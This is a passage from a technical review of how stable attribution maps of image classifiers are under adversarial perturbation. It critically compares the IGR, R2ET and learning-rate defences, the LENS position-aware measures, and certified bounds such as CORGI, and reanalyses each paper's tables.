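Wang and Kong's integrated gradients regulariser (IGR) adds λ(1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃))) to the loss of an existing form of adversarial training. They give a geometric reason for combining the regulariser with adversarial training. If all attributions are non-negative and the black baseline scores zero, the attributions add up to the class score, so the length of the map as a vector cannot exceed that score. A longer vector therefore guarantees a higher minimum score for the right class. On their account, adversarial training lengthens the vector and IGR preserves its direction. Real maps from integrated gradients contain negative scores, so their argument is more an intuition than a proof.

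IGR saves time by reusing the perturbed images that adversarial training has already found, instead of searching for the ones that change the attribution map most. The reused images are those most likely to change the predicted label, and they may not disturb the map most, so training may never include the perturbations that a top-k attack would find.

Wang and Kong also derive an effect on the neurons. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, they show that the cosine between two maps is approximately

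$$\frac{P(\text{active for both images})}{\sqrt{P(\text{active for } x)\; P(\text{active for } \tilde x)}}$$

where each P is the share of ReLU neurons with a positive input. A high cosine thus means that mostly the same neurons are active for both images. This fits the earlier account of fragility, in which the gradient of a ReLU network jumps when a perturbation switches neurons on or off.

### Wang and Kong's comparison of defences

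Their main experiment tested thirteen models on each of three datasets. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They ran a 200-step top-k attack on each model's integrated-gradients maps, with a budget of 0.3 for the first two datasets and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They attacked each image five times and averaged the scores, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the worst of three runs, so the later protocol is a slightly easier test for the defences.

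The table includes two methods related to adversarial training. TRADES adds a penalty when the predicted probabilities for the original and perturbed images differ, and MART makes that penalty larger for images the model classifies with low confidence. Each entry gives the top-k intersection followed by tau.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 32.2% / 0.10 | 42.8% / 0.19 | 46.7% / 0.17 |
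| IG-NORM | 36.1% / 0.16 | 51.8% / 0.34 | 74.5% / 0.58 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 41.5% / 0.22 | 57.3% / 0.41 | 78.7% / 0.69 |
| AdvAAT | 51.7% / 0.38 | 73.6% / 0.58 | 72.1% / 0.55 |
| Adversarial training | 34.4% / 0.18 | 32.0% / 0.15 | 72.2% / 0.56 |
| Adversarial training + IGR | 33.4% / 0.16 | 53.4% / 0.38 | 73.4% / 0.58 |
| TRADES | 36.4% / 0.21 | 57.0% / 0.26 | 78.3% / 0.69 |
| TRADES + AdvAAT | 52.0% / 0.43 | 79.2% / 0.58 | 71.3% / 0.52 |
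| TRADES + IGR | 56.1% / 0.45 | 80.6% / 0.66 | 80.3% / 0.69 |
| MART | 32.5% / 0.13 | 58.6% / 0.43 | 76.1% / 0.62 |
| MART + IGR | 37.3% / 0.19 | 58.0% / 0.43 | 76.6% / 0.63 |

TRADES with IGR has the best score in every column, but IGR's share of the improvement varies greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the overlap is 33.5 percentage points higher with TRADES and IGR than with ordinary training, but TRADES alone accounts for almost 32 of those points, and adding IGR barely changes tau. The table gives one value per model and no spread between training runs, so a gain of 2 points could be within the normal variation.

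On the two greyscale datasets, IGR improves TRADES much more. The overlap rises from 57 to 81 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 36 to 56 per cent on MNIST, and tau more than doubles on both.

Wang and Kong write that IGR improves all three kinds of adversarial training on both measures, but their table has two exceptions. Adding IGR to standard adversarial training on MNIST lowers both scores, and adding it to MART on Fashion-MNIST slightly lowers the overlap. They later acknowledge that the improvement is less significant in these two cases, and report that the neurons' activity also became only slightly more consistent, rising from 0.40 to 0.43 and from 0.67 to 0.69.

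On Fashion-MNIST, IGR raised the overlap of the adversarially trained model from 32 to 53 per cent but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images from 89.8 to 81.0 per cent. With TRADES, IGR raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.6 per cent.

The fairest comparison between the Pearson and cosine penalties is when each is added to TRADES. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, their overlap scores are within about 4 points of each other, and both are far better than TRADES alone. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson penalty lowers overlap by 7 points, while the cosine penalty raises it by 2. The cosine penalty therefore has an advantage, but most of the benefit on the greyscale images comes from having any such penalty.

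### Ranking thickness: R2ET

None of these penalties treats the top k pixels differently from the rest. Chen, Guo and colleagues start from the problem that one perturbed map can be closer to the original than another in l2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) and still keep fewer of its top pixels. In their example, which uses two perturbed maps of one image, the closer map keeps 36 per cent of the original's top 50 pixels and the more distant one keeps 92 per cent.

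Their smaller example, with six features of a person, shows how this can happen. The original scores are 1.2 for savings, 0.8 for income, 0.7 for education, 0.4 for spouse, 0.1 for race and 0.2 for age. One perturbation lowers income to 0.3 and raises spouse to 0.7. The distance from the original scores is 0.58, and spouse replaces income in the top three. Another lowers savings to 0.7, education to 0.6, spouse to 0.1 and age to 0.1. The distance is 0.60, but the top three features are the same. Distance counts a change in score the same whether or not it moves a feature into or out of the top k.

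They therefore work with the gap between a top feature i and another feature j, h(x, i, j) = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x). As long as this gap is positive, i ranks above j. Ranking thickness is the average gap on the way from the original image to nearby perturbed images x′:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big((1-t)x + t x',\; i,\; j\big)\,dt\right]$$

The top-k thickness averages this over all k(d − k) pairs of one feature in the top k and one outside it, where d is the number of features.

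Computing thickness during training would require many gradients for every image. A first-order approximation gives a lower bound for perturbations of length up to ε:

$$\Theta_{ij} \gtrsim h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\big\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\big\|_2$$

Hᵢ describes how quickly feature i's score changes as the image changes. The ranking is hard to disturb if the gap is wide to begin with, or if the scores change slowly. R2ET, the resulting training method, rewards both:

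$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\,\sum_{j > k} h(x,i,j) + \lambda_2 \|H(x)\|_2\Big]$$

The method trains a model to keep the same features on top, taking those features from the previous training step or from an already trained model. It adds only about two backward passes per training step because it never searches for perturbed images.

The average gap can stay the same even when a top pixel drops to last place. If the map's d scores add up to 1 and the top-k set holds a share m of the total, the gaps sum to dm − k, which depends only on m, the quantity that the original top-k attack lowers. A variant called R2ET-mm instead uses k separate pairs with the smallest gaps, where a swap is most likely.

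Chen, Guo and colleagues test their models with two attacks that take repeated gradient steps. The explanation ranking attack (ERAttack) minimises the sum of the gaps, so on a map that adds up to 1 it has the same objective as the original top-k attack. The MSE attack maximises the squared distance between the two maps. The table gives the top-k intersection first under ERAttack and then under the MSE attack, for the simple gradient or close variants of it. Adult contains census records with 28 features, and ADHD contains brain networks with 6,555 features.

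| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Adult | ADHD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 59.0% / 64.0% | 66.5% / 68.3% | 87.6% / 87.7% | 45.5% / 81.1% |
| Curvature penalty only | 85.2% / 90.2% | 77.1% / 78.7% | 87.1% / 87.2% | 58.2% / 83.7% |
| Gap term only | 82.8% / 89.7% | 67.3% / 72.2% | 97.5% / 97.7% | 60.7% / 86.8% |
| R2ET | 85.7% / 90.8% | 75.0% / 77.4% | 92.1% / 92.7% | 71.6% / 91.3% |
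| R2ET-mm | 85.3% / 91.4% | 78.0% / 79.1% | 87.8% / 87.9% | 58.8% / 87.5% |

The choice of attack matters most on the brain networks. The ordinary model keeps 81 per cent of its top features under the MSE attack but only 46 per cent under ERAttack, so an evaluator who used only the MSE attack would consider its explanations quite stable. On the two image datasets, the difference is 5 points or less.

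R2ET improves a lot on ordinary training for images, but most of the gain comes from the curvature penalty. An earlier method that used only this penalty scores within a point of the best R2ET variant on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap term, which is new, matters more for the census records and the brain networks. On the census records, adding the curvature penalty to the gap term lowers the score from 97.5 to 92.1 per cent.

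These MNIST figures are also not comparable with Wang and Kong's, because the task here is to judge whether two images, each a 3 or an 8, show the same digit. For both image datasets, k is 50 in the results table but 100 in the appendix, and the larger value would double the overlap expected by chance.

In this study, adversarial training does worse than ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with overlaps of 56.0 and 61.6 per cent under ERAttack, but better on the ADHD brain networks (59.4 against 45.5 per cent). The image results seem to contradict the two earlier papers, but the study uses a different method. Its program perturbs images to change their attribution maps, then trains the model only to label them correctly. Adversarial training usually perturbs images to raise the loss, and by completeness this limits the sum of the attributions.

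A network trained with R2ET for the simple gradient can also have steadier maps under other attribution methods. On MNIST with integrated gradients, R2ET scored 90.4 per cent under ERAttack and the ordinary model 82.8 per cent. The ordinary model had scored 59 per cent with the simple gradient, so most of the rise to 90.4 came from changing the attribution method rather than from R2ET training. On the census records with integrated gradients, the ordinary model kept 71.8 per cent of its top features and R2ET only 54.0, although Chen, Guo and colleagues write that R2ET and its variants score highest whatever the explanation method.

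To test thickness itself, they counted the steps an attack needed to first swap a top feature with another. For an R2ET model trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, the number of steps had a correlation of 0.89 with thickness and 0.06 with the size of the Hessian. But they estimated thickness from adversarially perturbed inputs, so the measurement already included an attack. On MNIST, where they counted the steps until the overlap fell below 80 per cent, the correlation with thickness was 0.77 when they used adversarial inputs but only about 0.3 when they used random Gaussian noise.

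### Steadier maps from a higher learning rate

If curvature matters so much for images, researchers might reduce it without adding a penalty. In a May 2026 preprint, Mehrpanah and colleagues do this by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

A single weight w near a minimum where the loss is ½cw² shows why. The curvature is c, and a step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weight moves away from the minimum. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore allows curvatures up to 20, while a rate of 0.5 allows them only up to 4. Training with a high learning rate cannot settle in sharp minima, so it ends up in flat ones. The effect is strongest at the "edge of stability", just below the rate at which training breaks down.

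This kind of flatness concerns the weights, whereas an attack changes the image. But the first layer of a network multiplies the image x by a matrix W, and a change δ to the image has the same effect as a change to the matrix:

$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, small changes to the image should hardly affect it either. Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this connection to all layers. They prove that a higher learning rate leads, on average, to input curvature that is approximately no larger. They assume a constant learning rate, a smooth loss, and training that is stable and close to convergence. They also assume that a ratio between the size of each layer's signal and its sensitivity does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked this last assumption on a small MNIST network.

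Their measure of fragility is the largest difference that an attack can produce between two maps after scaling each to length 1:

$$R = 2\sin(\alpha/2)$$

where α is the angle between the maps. The attacker's objective also subtracts a penalty for changing the model's output. R is another form of the cosine, since cos α = 1 − R²/2, so it shares the cosine's blind spot. The 101-pixel map with its faint pixels reversed has an R of only 0.06 but a tau of −0.96.

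The attack takes only ten steps for gradient-based maps. It differentiates the log-probability of the predicted class instead of the raw class score. The log-probability is curved even in a ReLU network, so the attacker has a gradient to follow without replacing ReLU with softplus. But that curvature fades as the predicted class's probability approaches 1, so the attack may be weak on very confident predictions.

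Mehrpanah and colleagues ran the main comparison on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Lower values of R mean steadier maps.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 R | Transformer accuracy | Transformer R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, lower learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
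| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flat minima by perturbing the weights during training. On the ResNet-50, a higher learning rate reduced the angle between maps from about 35 degrees to 6 and raised accuracy. An explicit penalty on the input gradient did about as well but made training roughly four times slower. The transformer had little room to improve because its maps were already fairly steady.

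The comparison somewhat favors the high learning rate. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the alternatives at the lower rate, because several of them broke down at higher rates, and tuned only the setting specific to each method. They have not yet tested the approach on the full ImageNet dataset or on pretrained transformers.

It also fails for a popular kind of transformer explanation, in which the map is taken directly from the attention weights. These weights control how much each patch draws on the others, and they are normalised to add up to 1. High learning rates concentrate them on fewer patches, which leaves more room for an attack to move them elsewhere, so the maps can become less stable. When the researchers removed the normalisation, a higher learning rate made these maps more stable too, though the result depended strongly on the activation function.

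Mehrpanah and colleagues report accuracy and training time next to R because a model's maps may become perfectly steady only once its predictions are useless. In the last row of the table, replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training lowered the ResNet-50's R to 0.00, the best value of all, but its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. This is probably because a heavily smoothed softplus is almost a straight line, so the network behaves much like a linear model. An attacker can hardly change such a model's map, but the network's weights no longer suit the function it computes.

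## Measures that allow for small shifts in position

The top-k intersection, Kendall's tau, the cosine and the l1 distance do not use the pixels' positions in the image, so shuffling the pixels of two attribution maps in exactly the same way would leave all four unchanged. A highlight that moves by one pixel can therefore get the same score as one that moves across the picture.

The table gives the scores for four perturbations of an attribution map on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with k set to 28. The map's whole weight is spread evenly along a vertical line in column 14, and each perturbation moves that line. Only the measures in the last three columns use position.

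| Where the line goes | Top-28 intersection | Kendall's tau (tau-b) | Centre displacement | LENS, one-pixel tolerance | Earth mover's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Column 15 | 0% | −0.04 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Column 16 | 0% | −0.04 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Column 24 | 0% | −0.04 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Upper half to column 4, lower half to column 24 | 0% | −0.04 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

A thin line is the worst case. A solid square of 32 by 32 pixels would still cover 97 per cent of its original pixels after a shift of one column. But gradient maps tend to be grainy, with bright pixels next to dark ones, so a small shift can reduce their overlap much more than it would for a solid shape.

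### Displacement of the centre

One measure that does use position is the distance that a map's centre of mass moves, which Ghorbani and colleagues found closer to their impression of the change than overlap or rank correlation. Their evidence for this is thin, consisting of example maps and snapshots from one run of the mass-centre attack, with no viewer ratings or correlation coefficient. That attack also maximises this distance, so it was bound to score well on it. The centre can also stay still when the highlighted areas move. In the last row of the table, the two halves of the line move ten columns in opposite directions, and the centre's displacement is zero.

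### LENS: counting near misses

Kamath and colleagues instead modify the top-k intersection so that a near miss counts as a match. They call their measures LENS, for "locality-sensitive". As before, Sₖ and Tₖ are the original and perturbed top-k sets. For any set A, let N_w(A) contain every position within w rows and w columns of a pixel in A, so that each pixel grows into a square with sides of 2w + 1. The two basic scores are

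$$w\text{-LENS-recall} = \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}, \qquad w\text{-LENS-precision} = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie near an original one. Precision is the share of original top pixels that have a new one nearby. At w = 0, both equal the top-k intersection. Search engine researchers would normally swap the two names, treating the original set as the correct answer.

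The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose half of the new top pixels stay in the original highlight, spread so that every original pixel has one nearby, and the other half move to a patch of sky. Precision is then 100 per cent and recall is 50 per cent.

Widening a set never removes a pixel from it, so neither score can be lower than the top-k intersection, and neither can fall as w grows. Kamath and colleagues prove a version of this as their first proposition. A higher LENS score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a map is stable. On an image of 128 by 128 pixels, any two maps would score 100 per cent with w = 127. Even with w = 1, a highlight that moves across the picture one pixel at a time scores 100 per cent at every step, although the steps can add up to a large shift.

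For one flower photograph under the top-k attack, with k = 1,000, the top-k intersection of the integrated-gradients maps is 14 per cent. Allowing one pixel of tolerance raises recall to 25 per cent and precision to 37 per cent, and allowing two raises them to 40 and 62 per cent. Most of the new top pixels are still more than two pixels away from every original one, so this highlight has moved by more than a small shift.

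### The chance level of LENS

Two unrelated maps also score higher with LENS than with plain overlap. If the new top pixels fall at random among the d positions, the expected recall is the share of the image that the widened original set covers:

$$\text{chance level} = \frac{|N_w(S_k)|}{d}$$

This depends on the shape of the highlight, unlike k/d. A square block of 100 pixels on an MNIST image grows from 10 by 10 to 12 by 12 and covers 18 per cent of the image. If the same 100 pixels are scattered at random, their 3 by 3 squares cover about 69 per cent.

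The table compares both extremes with the average scores that Kamath and colleagues report for integrated gradients on ordinarily trained models. The chance levels are calculated from k, w and the image sizes.

| Images and tolerance | Top-k attack: plain overlap | Top-k attack: LENS recall | Top-k attack: LENS precision | Random noise: LENS recall | Chance, solid block | Chance, scattered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
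| MNIST, w = 1 | 46% | 62% | 94% | 88% | 18% | 69% |
| Fashion-MNIST, w = 1 | 38% | 91% | 94% | 94% | 18% | 69% |
| Flower, w = 2 | 18% | 41% | 51% | 97% | 8% | 78% |
| ImageNet, w = 3 | 5% | 28% | 32% | 85% | 3% | 61% |

Kamath and colleagues emphasise that precision is above 90 per cent on the two greyscale collections, and conclude that the attack's changes there are more local than people had thought. The recall score on MNIST is inconsistent with this conclusion, because 38 per cent of the new top pixels after the attack are more than one position away from every original top pixel.

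Both scores are high on Fashion-MNIST, but they may largely reflect the shape of the clothes. If a garment fills half the image and each map's top 100 pixels are scattered at random within it, a top pixel in the new map has about a 93 per cent chance of being next to one from the original map. The measured recall of 91 per cent could therefore come from two maps that share only the garment's outline.

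LENS is most informative on the photographs. On ImageNet, noise alone displaces 69 per cent of the top pixels, but with a tolerance of three pixels, 85 per cent of the top pixels after noise count as matches, well above even the level for scattered pixels. Only 28 per cent match after the attack. The loss from noise is 73 per cent of the loss from the attack when measured by plain overlap, but 21 per cent when measured by recall. On flowers, the corresponding figures are 22 and 5 per cent.

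Noise therefore mostly shifts the top pixels within a neighbourhood, while the attack moves them further. This supports the criticism that plain overlap makes random noise look like a strong attack. It also strengthens the case that the top-k attack has an effect that noise doesn't, which makes it harder to explain the fragility away using LENS.

### Smoothed rank correlations

For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues smooth both maps before comparing them. Every pixel's score aₚ becomes the sum of the scores in its window, divided by the number of positions in a full window:

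$$\tilde a^{(w)}_{i} = \frac{1}{(2w+1)^2}\sum_{p \in N_w(i)} a_p$$

LENS-Kendall and LENS-Spearman are Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho computed on the smoothed maps. With 3 by 3 windows, both correlations rose on all four smaller collections under the top-k attack.

The rise in tau after smoothing is not automatic, unlike the rise in LENS recall and precision. Take a row of four pixels whose scores change from (10, 1, 2, 3) to (3.5, 1, 2, 3). The order is the same, so tau is 1. Adding each pixel's neighbours to it gives (11, 13, 6, 5) before and (4.5, 6.5, 6, 5) after, and tau falls to 0.33. That drop seems reasonable, since the first pixel lost most of its score. Plain tau does not use the sizes of the scores, but smoothing lets them affect the ranking.

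Kamath and colleagues also prove that smoothing never increases the l2 distance between two maps, so an existing upper bound on that distance for simple gradients still holds for the smoothed versions. Smoothing can also shrink the differences between pixels within a map, so a smaller distance between two maps does not guarantee that the pixels keep their order.

### Spreading out the top pixels

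The second proposal changes which pixels are compared. Kamath and colleagues argue that a map is easier to attack if its top pixels are concentrated in one small area of an image that has several important parts. They therefore pick k "diverse" pixels. They take the pixel with the highest score, exclude the window around it, and repeat with the remaining pixels until they have k.

In the same flower photograph, the two spread-out sets overlap by 22 per cent without tolerance. Recall is 87 per cent with one pixel of tolerance and 95 per cent with two. Tolerance alone had raised the score from 14 to 40 per cent, so most of the rise from 14 to 95 per cent comes from selecting spread-out pixels.

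Requiring a minimum distance between selected pixels brings in many that were never near the top of the ranking. Suppose the original top 1,000 pixels roughly fill a 32 by 32 block. If selected pixels must be at least three rows or columns apart, the block has room for only 121 of them, and the other 879 have to come from elsewhere in the image. A high score is then weak evidence that the brightest area stayed where it was.

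The spacing also raises the chance level. With picks at least three pixels apart, the 3 by 3 squares around them cannot overlap, so 1,000 picks cover 9,000 of the photograph's 16,384 positions, or 55 per cent, minus any parts of squares cut off at the border. A tolerance of two pixels widens each square to 5 by 5. By a rough estimate, randomly placed picks that obey the spacing rule would then cover more than 90 per cent of the positions, so a score of 95 per cent is hardly better than chance.

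Kamath and colleagues show examples with this spacing and with a narrower one, where picks need to be only two pixels apart, but do not state which spacing produced the 95 per cent score. The narrower spacing lowers the guaranteed coverage to about a quarter of the image, but random picks would still cover around 80 per cent. The score of 87 per cent with one pixel of tolerance is better evidence of stability, because 1,000 squares of 3 by 3 pixels can cover at most 55 per cent of the image.

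The averages for flowers show how little the combined measure can distinguish. All the scores below are recall with a tolerance of two pixels.

| Training | Top-k attack | Top-k attack, spread-out pixels | Random noise | Random noise, spread-out pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 41% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Adversarial | 84% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 87% | 97% | 99% | 98% |

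Without the spreading, LENS scores distinguish the attack from noise and the defended models from the ordinary one. Adding the spreading shrinks the gap between ordinary and adversarial training from 43 points to less than three. The small remaining gap could mean that the ordinary model was nearly as stable all along, or that the scores are too close to their maximum to show a difference.

The greedy procedure that Kamath and colleagues use to choose pixels does not always find the spaced set with the highest total score. They write that it does because such sets form a matroid, a mathematical structure for which greedy choices are always optimal, but spaced sets do not form a matroid in general. For example, if the procedure must choose two pixels that are not neighbours from a row with the scores 9, 10, 9 and 1, it takes the 10, which rules out both 9s, and then the 1, for a total of 11.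 Choosing the two 9s would give 18.

The same example shows that the selection can be unstable. If the 10 drops to 8.9, the program picks the two 9s instead, and the two selections share no pixels. This may be why spreading lowers the plain overlap on MNIST under random noise from 74 to 20 per cent. If so, the tolerance has to make up for instability that the selection introduced.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet

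Kamath and colleagues claim that adversarially trained models have more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. They base the claim about larger datasets on a comparison of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially with a budget of 8/255. They used about 500 images, a k of 1,000 and six attribution methods. These include image × gradient, which multiplies the simple gradient by the pixel's value, and GradSHAP, which averages gradients over random points between the image and a set of baselines.

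| Attribution method | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, adversarial | LENS recall (w = 3), ordinary | LENS recall (w = 3), adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Image × gradient | 33% | 17% | 78% | 73% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10% | 24% | 25% | 41% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |
| GradSHAP | 23% | 17% | 65% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |

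By plain overlap, the adversarially trained network has less stable maps for four of the six methods. The exceptions are DeepLIFT, where its score is nearly twice as high, and layer-wise relevance propagation. By LENS recall, which Kamath and colleagues consider the better measure, its maps are more stable for four of the six. The claim that the advantage disappears therefore depends on plain overlap, the measure they criticise.

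DeepLIFT's 97 per cent is hard to explain. On the two greyscale collections, its scores are within about a percentage point of those for image × gradient, but on the adversarially trained ImageNet network its overlap is more than three times as high. A difference in implementation could explain the gap, so this row is weak evidence for either side.

The experiment also used only random sign noise, whereas Chen and colleagues had found the advantage of adversarial training under the top-k attack. A network can lose that advantage under noise but keep it under attack, as happened for integrated gradients on MNIST, which has the smallest images. The difference that Kamath and colleagues attribute to dataset size may therefore come partly from the kind of perturbation.

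### The survey of viewers

Whether near misses should count as matches depends partly on what people see, so Kamath and colleagues ran a survey. Participants saw a flower photograph with two integrated-gradients maps, without being told which map belonged to a perturbed image. They chose one of five answers:

1. Both maps are similar and explain the image well.
2. Both explain the image well but are dissimilar.
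3. Only map A explains the image well, and B is different.
4. Only map B explains the image well, and A is different.
5. Neither map explains the image well.

In the main result, 70.4 per cent agreed with LENS and 29.6 per cent with top-k intersection. In the sample question, A is the original map and B is the attacked one. Answers 1, 2 and 4 count as agreement with LENS and answer 3 as agreement with top-k intersection, while answer 5 is excluded.

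This grouping makes the result almost uninformative. Only people who gave answer 1 found the maps similar, which is what a high LENS score means. People who gave answer 2 or 4 noticed a difference, which is what one would expect from a low top-k intersection. For one photograph, Kamath and colleagues report that more than half of those counted as agreeing with LENS preferred the perturbed map. If participants had picked at random among the four counted answers, 75 per cent would have been counted as agreeing with LENS.

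The headline comes from the first of three comparisons in the appendix:

| Perturbation | Top-1000 intersection | LENS precision (w = 3) | Counted as agreeing with LENS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k attack | 34% | 93% | 70% |
| Top-k attack | 8% | 52% | 81% |
| Random noise | 36% | 80% | 94% |

Agreement is lowest where the LENS score is highest. Kamath and colleagues do not give the number of participants, but the percentages match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers, so the groups may have been that small. A more useful survey would have people rate the similarity of many pairs of maps, then check which measure best predicts their ratings.

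### Attacks that aim at LENS

The top-k attack is not designed to lower LENS, so a high LENS score after it could mean either that the map is stable or that the attack was aimed at the wrong measure. Kamath and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at LENS precision, but it was weaker than the top-k attack, so it doesn't show which is true. A good attack on a measure should lower that measure at least as much as an attack designed for something else.

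In their own ImageNet results, the mass-centre attack, which does not target LENS either, lowered precision to 21 per cent, compared with 32 for the top-k attack, although its recall was higher (40 against 28 per cent). An attacker could also use Algorithm 1 to reduce the total attribution score across the widened region N_w(Sₖ) instead of only on Sₖ. If none of the new top pixels fell in that region, LENS recall and precision would both be zero.

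### Later work and other distances

LENS has not replaced the older measures, which Wang and Kong still used in 2024. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, cite an earlier version of the LENS paper for the point that existing measures react to random changes in the input. But they respond by redefining which inputs count as similar, and they compare the maps by l2 distance, which also ignores position.

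*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows. The index includes each pixel's neighbours in the comparison but still matches patterns position by position, so shifting a grainy map by one pixel can lower the score considerably.

The earth mover's distance handles shifts more gradually. It treats each map as a pile of sand with a total weight of 1 and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other, where the cost is the weight moved times the distance:

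$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert_2$$

Here γᵢⱼ is the weight moved from pixel i to pixel j, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions. The user doesn't have to choose k or a tolerance. In the example with the vertical line, the distances are 1, 2, 10 and 10. LENS, by contrast, has a sharp cut-off. With w = 1, it drops from 100 per cent to 0 when the shift increases from one column to two.

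Two recent papers use this distance for other comparisons. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) measures how far a map is from the pixels known to matter, and divides the result by the largest distance between any two pixels so that results are comparable across image sizes. *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (2026) compares the positive attributions of two kinds of model on medical scans.

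Computation is one obstacle to using this measure in attack tests. The second paper's method needs the distance between every pair of pixels, which is about 17 million pairs for its 64 by 64 grid but 2.7 billion for a 227 by 227 ImageNet photograph. Averaging the map into coarser blocks first would reduce the computation. The measure also covers the whole map rather than only its top pixels. If the top 1,000 pixels hold a fifth of the weight and an attack moves them 50 positions while the rest stay in place, the measured distance is at most 10, the same as if the entire map had shifted by 10 positions.

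## What an attack score leaves unproved, and certified bounds

All the measures so far, whether or not they use position, compare the original map with the map of a single perturbed image, the one that the attack returned. The budget allows countless other images, and one of them might disturb the map far more. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, define the number that an attack score only approximates, which is the smallest overlap over every image x̃ within a distance ρ of the original:

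$$R^*(x,k) = \min_{\|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho} R(x,\tilde x,k)$$

Here R is the number of pixels that the two top-k sets share. Computing R* exactly is probably intractable for most modern networks, but researchers can close in on it from both sides. Any perturbed image within the budget has an overlap of R* or more, so an attack gives an upper limit. A certified bound, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the overlap below a stated value, gives a lower limit:

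$$R^{\text{cert}} \le R^* \le R^{\text{attack}}$$

Suppose an attack leaves 60 of the top 100 pixels in place and a certificate guarantees that at least 25 will stay. The worst case is then from 25 to 60. An attack that leaves only 5 proves that the map can change drastically, but one that leaves 95 doesn't prove that the map is stable, because a different search might find a worse case.

The minimum covers all the images, even those whose label changes. Including them cannot raise the minimum, so a certificate for all images also holds for the ones a top-k attack is allowed to use.

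### How an attack can miss an unstable map

A search with too few steps may stop while the overlap is still falling. On a small traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found that going beyond 300 steps made little difference. But extra steps don't help a search stuck at a point where every small change puts weight back on the original top pixels. Levine and colleagues therefore start their version of the attack from random points and repeat it up to five times. They also shorten any step that would change the label, whereas the original attack may have to discard its strongest images at the end.

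The gradient can also steer the search poorly. When softplus replaces ReLU, the second derivative is only 0.00005 if a neuron's input is 10 away from the border between two linear regions. A distant border therefore hardly affects the direction of the search, even if crossing it would rearrange the map. The finished image may also disturb the softplus copy's map more than the real network's.

Levine and colleagues attacked their own defence, but its maps have no gradient, so they attacked a relaxed version that has one. They also built the perturbed images on a separately trained softplus network. A high overlap after such an attack could be partly due to these substitutions.

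Even when an attack's search reaches its goal, the reported top-k overlap can stay high if the attack's surrogate objective or k does not match the evaluation.

Training a network against an attack makes its score under that attack harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images from their own attack, and its top-k overlap under that attack rose from 57 to over 80 per cent. The network had learned to resist this attack, but a different one might still lower the overlap, and they note that the training method provides no certificate of robustness.

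Researchers can tighten the upper limit by keeping the lowest overlap for each image from any attack, repetition or noise pattern.

### Bounding every score: CORGI

CORGI, Gu and colleagues' method, certifies an ordinary class activation map, whose scores are weighted sums of values from the network's last convolutional layer. An existing program, CNN-Cert, works through the network layer by layer to find lower and upper limits for each of these values over all images within the budget.

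CORGI combines these limits into a range for each score. Suppose a score is twice a first value, which can lie between 3 and 4, minus a second value, which can lie between 1 and 2. The score is then at least 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and at most 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. If every top-k pixel's lower limit is at least as high as every other pixel's upper limit, the top-k set cannot change. A binary search finds the largest budget for which this holds.

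The "no entry" sign that lost the first of its top 15 pixels at an attack budget of 0.002 had a certified budget of 0.0009. Across 200 images of two kinds of sign, the smallest successful attack budget was typically about five times the certified budget (medians of 4.7 and 5.0). These medians exclude nine images with much larger ratios, for which Gu and colleagues describe the attack's budget as abnormally large. The search may have missed smaller perturbations for those images.

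Part of the remaining gap comes from the certificate, which covers the case where every top pixel's attribution falls to its lower limit while every other pixel's rises to its upper limit. There may be no single image for which all of this happens at once.

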